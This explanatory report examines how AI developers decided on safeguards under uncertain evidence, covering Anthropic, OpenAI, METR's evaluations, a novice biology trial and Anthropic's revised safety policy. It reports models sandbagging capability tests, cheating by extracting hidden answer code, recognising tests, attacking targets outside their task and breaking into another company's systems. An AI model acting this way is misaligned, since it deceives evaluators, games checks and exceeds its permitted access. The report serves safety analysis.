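The main safeguard was separate language models that checked requests and answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic expected this to require a "moderate" amount of extra computing and to block some legitimate requests by mistake, but gave no figure for either. Organisations that passed Anthropic's checks could get exemptions. To make the model harder to steal, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data could leave its systems.

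In July 2025, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and run code for its users. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards for a High model anyway. The agent would refuse requests that might help someone make a biological weapon, and other systems would flag suspicious requests for experts to review. A member of OpenAI's staff quoted in Fortune (2025) believed that releasing the agent without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible".

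Outsiders disagreed about how much this achieved. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, called the rating a significant step. *ChatGPT Agent*, a post by a writer whose website checks AI companies' safety claims, objected that OpenAI's standard for protecting a model rated High from theft was too vague for outsiders to check whether the company had met it. If that is right, the public can learn from the rating how cautious OpenAI wants to be, but not how much protection it has put in place.

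### A trial with 153 novices

That same summer, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest experiment so far on whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Half could use the internet without AI, while the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial was harmless. About four-fifths of the participants were studying or had studied science or engineering, so they were fairly close to the people Anthropic's threshold describes.

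The main test was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the group with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% versus 55.3%). If AI had no effect, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, just missing the usual 5% standard. Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% versus 62.5%) and met that standard.

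So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect, so its main result is only weak evidence that the safeguards were unnecessary. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they found, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time. After seeing the results, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

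A determined attacker might gain more from AI than these participants did. Two-fifths of the group with AI never uploaded a picture of their work to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Newer models and better tools may also help more. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. But their participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would.

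Hong and colleagues published their trial in February 2026, nine months after Anthropic had to decide on safeguards for Opus 4. Several more models had come out by then, including OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex two weeks earlier. A company that had waited for the trial would have lost most of a year and still not known whether the safeguards were necessary.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the tests it passed

In November 2025, OpenAI judged that its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not reach the High level of cybersecurity capability, but expected later models to do so soon. It then began planning "as though each new model could reach" that level, which amounts to planning on the highest projection.

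OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) shows how the company applied the standard in February. OpenAI uses three sets of tests as warning signs: professional hacking puzzles, attacks on web applications with known kinds of flaw, and multi-step attacks on a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex met the threshold on all three, while earlier models had fallen short on at least one. It passed 80% of the network scenarios, compared with about 53% for the previous model.

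OpenAI regards passing all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, so a failure is much more informative than a pass. Suppose the company initially gives a model a 10% chance of being High, and half of all models that are not High would still pass. After a pass, the chance rises to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 18%. The model is still probably below the threshold, but 18% is more than enough to act on if a missing safeguard would do nine times as much harm as an unneeded one. After a failure, the chance would fall to zero if every High model passed, or to about 2% if one in ten failed.

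A model's failure on a capability test may be less reassuring than it seems, because models can hide what they can do. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately answered questions badly in subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases it had reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its release. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals on its biology tests as successes, so that refusing does not make a model look less capable.

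The network test also tends to produce a high estimate of the model's ability, because a model passes a scenario if it succeeds once in 16 attempts. A model with only a 5% chance of success at each attempt would pass 56% of the time. Allowing repeated attempts is sensible when testing for a dangerous ability, since an attacker can keep trying. But it makes the headline 80% a poor measure of how reliably the model can attack a network, and a real target might notice the failed attempts. However, the model solved none of a further set of multi-stage attack scenarios from Irregular, an outside security company.

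OpenAI's public statements blurred the difference between precaution and fact. According to Fortune (2026), chief executive Sam Altman called GPT-5.3-Codex the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, while the company's announcement said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could fully automate attacks. Someone who read only Altman's post would have thought OpenAI believed the model had reached that level, when the company was treating it that way as a precaution.

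The safeguards seem to have caused most users little inconvenience. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors sent suspicious requests to an older and less capable model, GPT-5.2, and the company expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic". But people who often used the riskier functions, including many legitimate security researchers, had to verify their identity to keep access.

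### Three time horizons for one model

In these cases the testers agreed on the scores. METR (2026) could not settle on a score when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, depended on how METR counted such attempts.

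| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | too long for METR to measure reliably |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. Even with those included, only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

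METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust, so it used other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress. From these it concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. The remedy for the optimizer's curse similarly gives little weight to a noisy estimate.

The right way to count cheating also depends on which danger is being assessed. Stealing the answer to a research problem is not evidence that a model can do research, so the low figure is the better guide to whether the model could automate AI development. But the theft is some evidence that the model can break into computer systems, so a developer worried about cyberattacks should look closely at the attempts that METR's usual method scores as failures.

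### Which reading each rule would use

Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 100 hours, and a missing safeguard is nine times as bad as an unneeded one. The rules from earlier sections would have the developer use the evidence in different ways.

| Rule | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | Effect of AI in the biology trial |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | All three readings, weighted by probability | The whole range, centred near 1.4 times |
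| Maximin | Over 270 hours | 2.62 times, or more if that is realistic |
| Minimax regret | 11.3 hours and over 270 | 0.74 and 2.62 times |

Maximin and minimax regret both require the safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, however unlikely the developer considers the highest reading, because leaving them out could cause nine times the loss of adding them. Minimax regret was more moderate when the institute could fund 92 teams instead of 100, but a yes-or-no choice has no middle option.

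A developer minimising expected cost needs to weight the three ways of counting by probability. Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with the lowest weight on the highest figure. The chance that safeguards are needed is then about 23%, which is a clear reason to add them because the threshold for acting is 10%. The highest figure, the only one above 100 hours, contributes 10 percentage points. The rest comes from the middle reading, which is so uncertain that, by a rough calculation from its interval, it leaves about a 45% chance of a horizon above 100 hours. A developer who looked only at the three central figures would have put the total at 10% and thought the decision much closer than it was.

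The same reasoning applies to the biology trial. Suppose the safeguards are necessary only if the true effect is at least a doubling of a novice's chance of success. The estimate of 1.42 falls short of that, but the interval of 0.74 to 2.62 implies roughly a 13% chance that the true effect is at least that large. If wrongly dropping the safeguards is nine times as bad as wrongly keeping them, the threshold is 10% and the developer should keep them. If it is only four times as bad, the threshold rises to 20% and the developer should drop them. The 13% takes the pooled estimate at face value, and Hong and colleagues' warning about the worst case is a reason to raise it somewhat.

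A finding of "no significant difference" can still justify precautions, because statistical tests of this kind normally treat a false alarm as a more serious error than a missed danger, and a developer deciding whether to protect the public has the opposite priority.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, announced that after a few days of preliminary tests the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had Critical cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor all of the model's tool use.

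The evidence became much stronger over the next 25 days. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model first got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two previously unreported flaws. Experts then watched it break out of a well-protected browser and take full control of an operating system. On 1 September OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model.

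These precautions were far more burdensome than the earlier ones. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models OpenAI meant to release, and "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Monitoring took about 20% as much computing as the work it checked. The two-week pause, though, was a response to a break-in in July, not to doubt about Astra. During a hacking test, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

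Safeguards will also inconvenience users. OpenAI planned to limit Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first, before letting more defenders use them. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards may also interrupt legitimate work unrelated to security. OpenAI expected them to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

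Suppose the stricter controls cost 20 million dollars over the 25 days before 1 September, and an escape by a Critical model would do a billion dollars of damage. Applying the controls early was then better than waiting if they lowered the chance of an escape in that period by at least two percentage points. After the break-in at Hugging Face, a reduction that large seems plausible, though both sums are guesses.

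Astra's good behaviour in one test could mean that it is safer or that it is better at hiding misbehaviour. OpenAI placed tempting targets in a simulated version of the hacking test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the targets in 56% of the runs and Astra in none, and OpenAI regards Astra as its best-behaved model so far. But METR had warned in June that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR had seen GPT-5.6 Sol reason about being in a test, and a clean record is weaker evidence of safety when a model can recognise the test.

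### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers face this problem on a larger scale, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to interpret. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which makes no policy recommendations.

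Entrenchment is less of a danger when a measure is easy to reverse, as Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 4 were meant to be. In practice, precautions tend to stay in place. OpenAI carried its High rating in biology over from ChatGPT agent to GPT-5 and then to GPT-5.3-Codex. That may well have been right, since each model was more capable than the last. But a company that never removes a safeguard cannot rely on reversibility to limit the downsides of caution. It would help to set a date or test result that would lead it to reconsider, as the auditors of the swine flu programme recommended.

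AI models are also becoming harder to test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release. Developers will therefore be unable to rule out such abilities more often, and will spend more on safeguards that may not be necessary.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause the development and release of its models if it could not put adequate protections in place before they reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February, removed that commitment. It relies on published safety roadmaps and on risk reports, with provision for outside review, and includes recommendations for the whole industry.

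Anthropic mainly argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped while others continued, the company wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It also cited the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost, and said that the industry had not reached the agreement about risks that it had once hoped for.

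The critical ratio shows when this argument works. Suppose a model would do 10 units of harm if it turned out to be dangerous, and pausing does 1 unit of harm whether or not the model is dangerous. If the pause prevents all 10 units, it is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above 10%. But if less careful rivals then take the lead and do 8 units of harm, the pause prevents only 2, and the chance has to be above 50%. If they do more than 9, pausing alone is never worthwhile. Adding safeguards to a model that stays on the market doesn't let rivals take the lead, so the same inconclusive test result can justify safeguards but not a pause.

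But every company can say this about its rivals, and if they all do, none will pause. PC Gamer described the change as Anthropic ditching its defining safety promise because everybody else was racing ahead. OpenAI's decisions six months later suggest that Anthropic may have overstated the difficulty of pausing. OpenAI stopped some of its most important training for two weeks and held back its largest run for longer, while its competitors carried on. However, a pause of a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than one with no end date, and OpenAI paused only after its agents had attacked another company.

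The old pledge to pause also protected Anthropic, in a way that case-by-case decisions cannot, against the pressure it would feel when a valuable model was almost ready. An Anthropic board member told critics, in effect, that the company no longer wanted to tie itself to the mast, a phrase Semafor quotes. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has himself tied up so that he cannot steer towards the Sirens when he hears them. Without an advance promise, the decision to pause depends on danger estimates from people whose employer would lose money by acting on them. If they need a 10% chance of danger to justify a delay that costs billions, they have a strong reason to settle on 9%.

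Outside reviewers can reduce this conflict of interest only if they are free to publish what they find. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its post. METR says OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions, but advises the public not to treat the arrangement as robust formal oversight. Anthropic says it put three further versions of its own policy into effect between 2 April and 26 May 2026.
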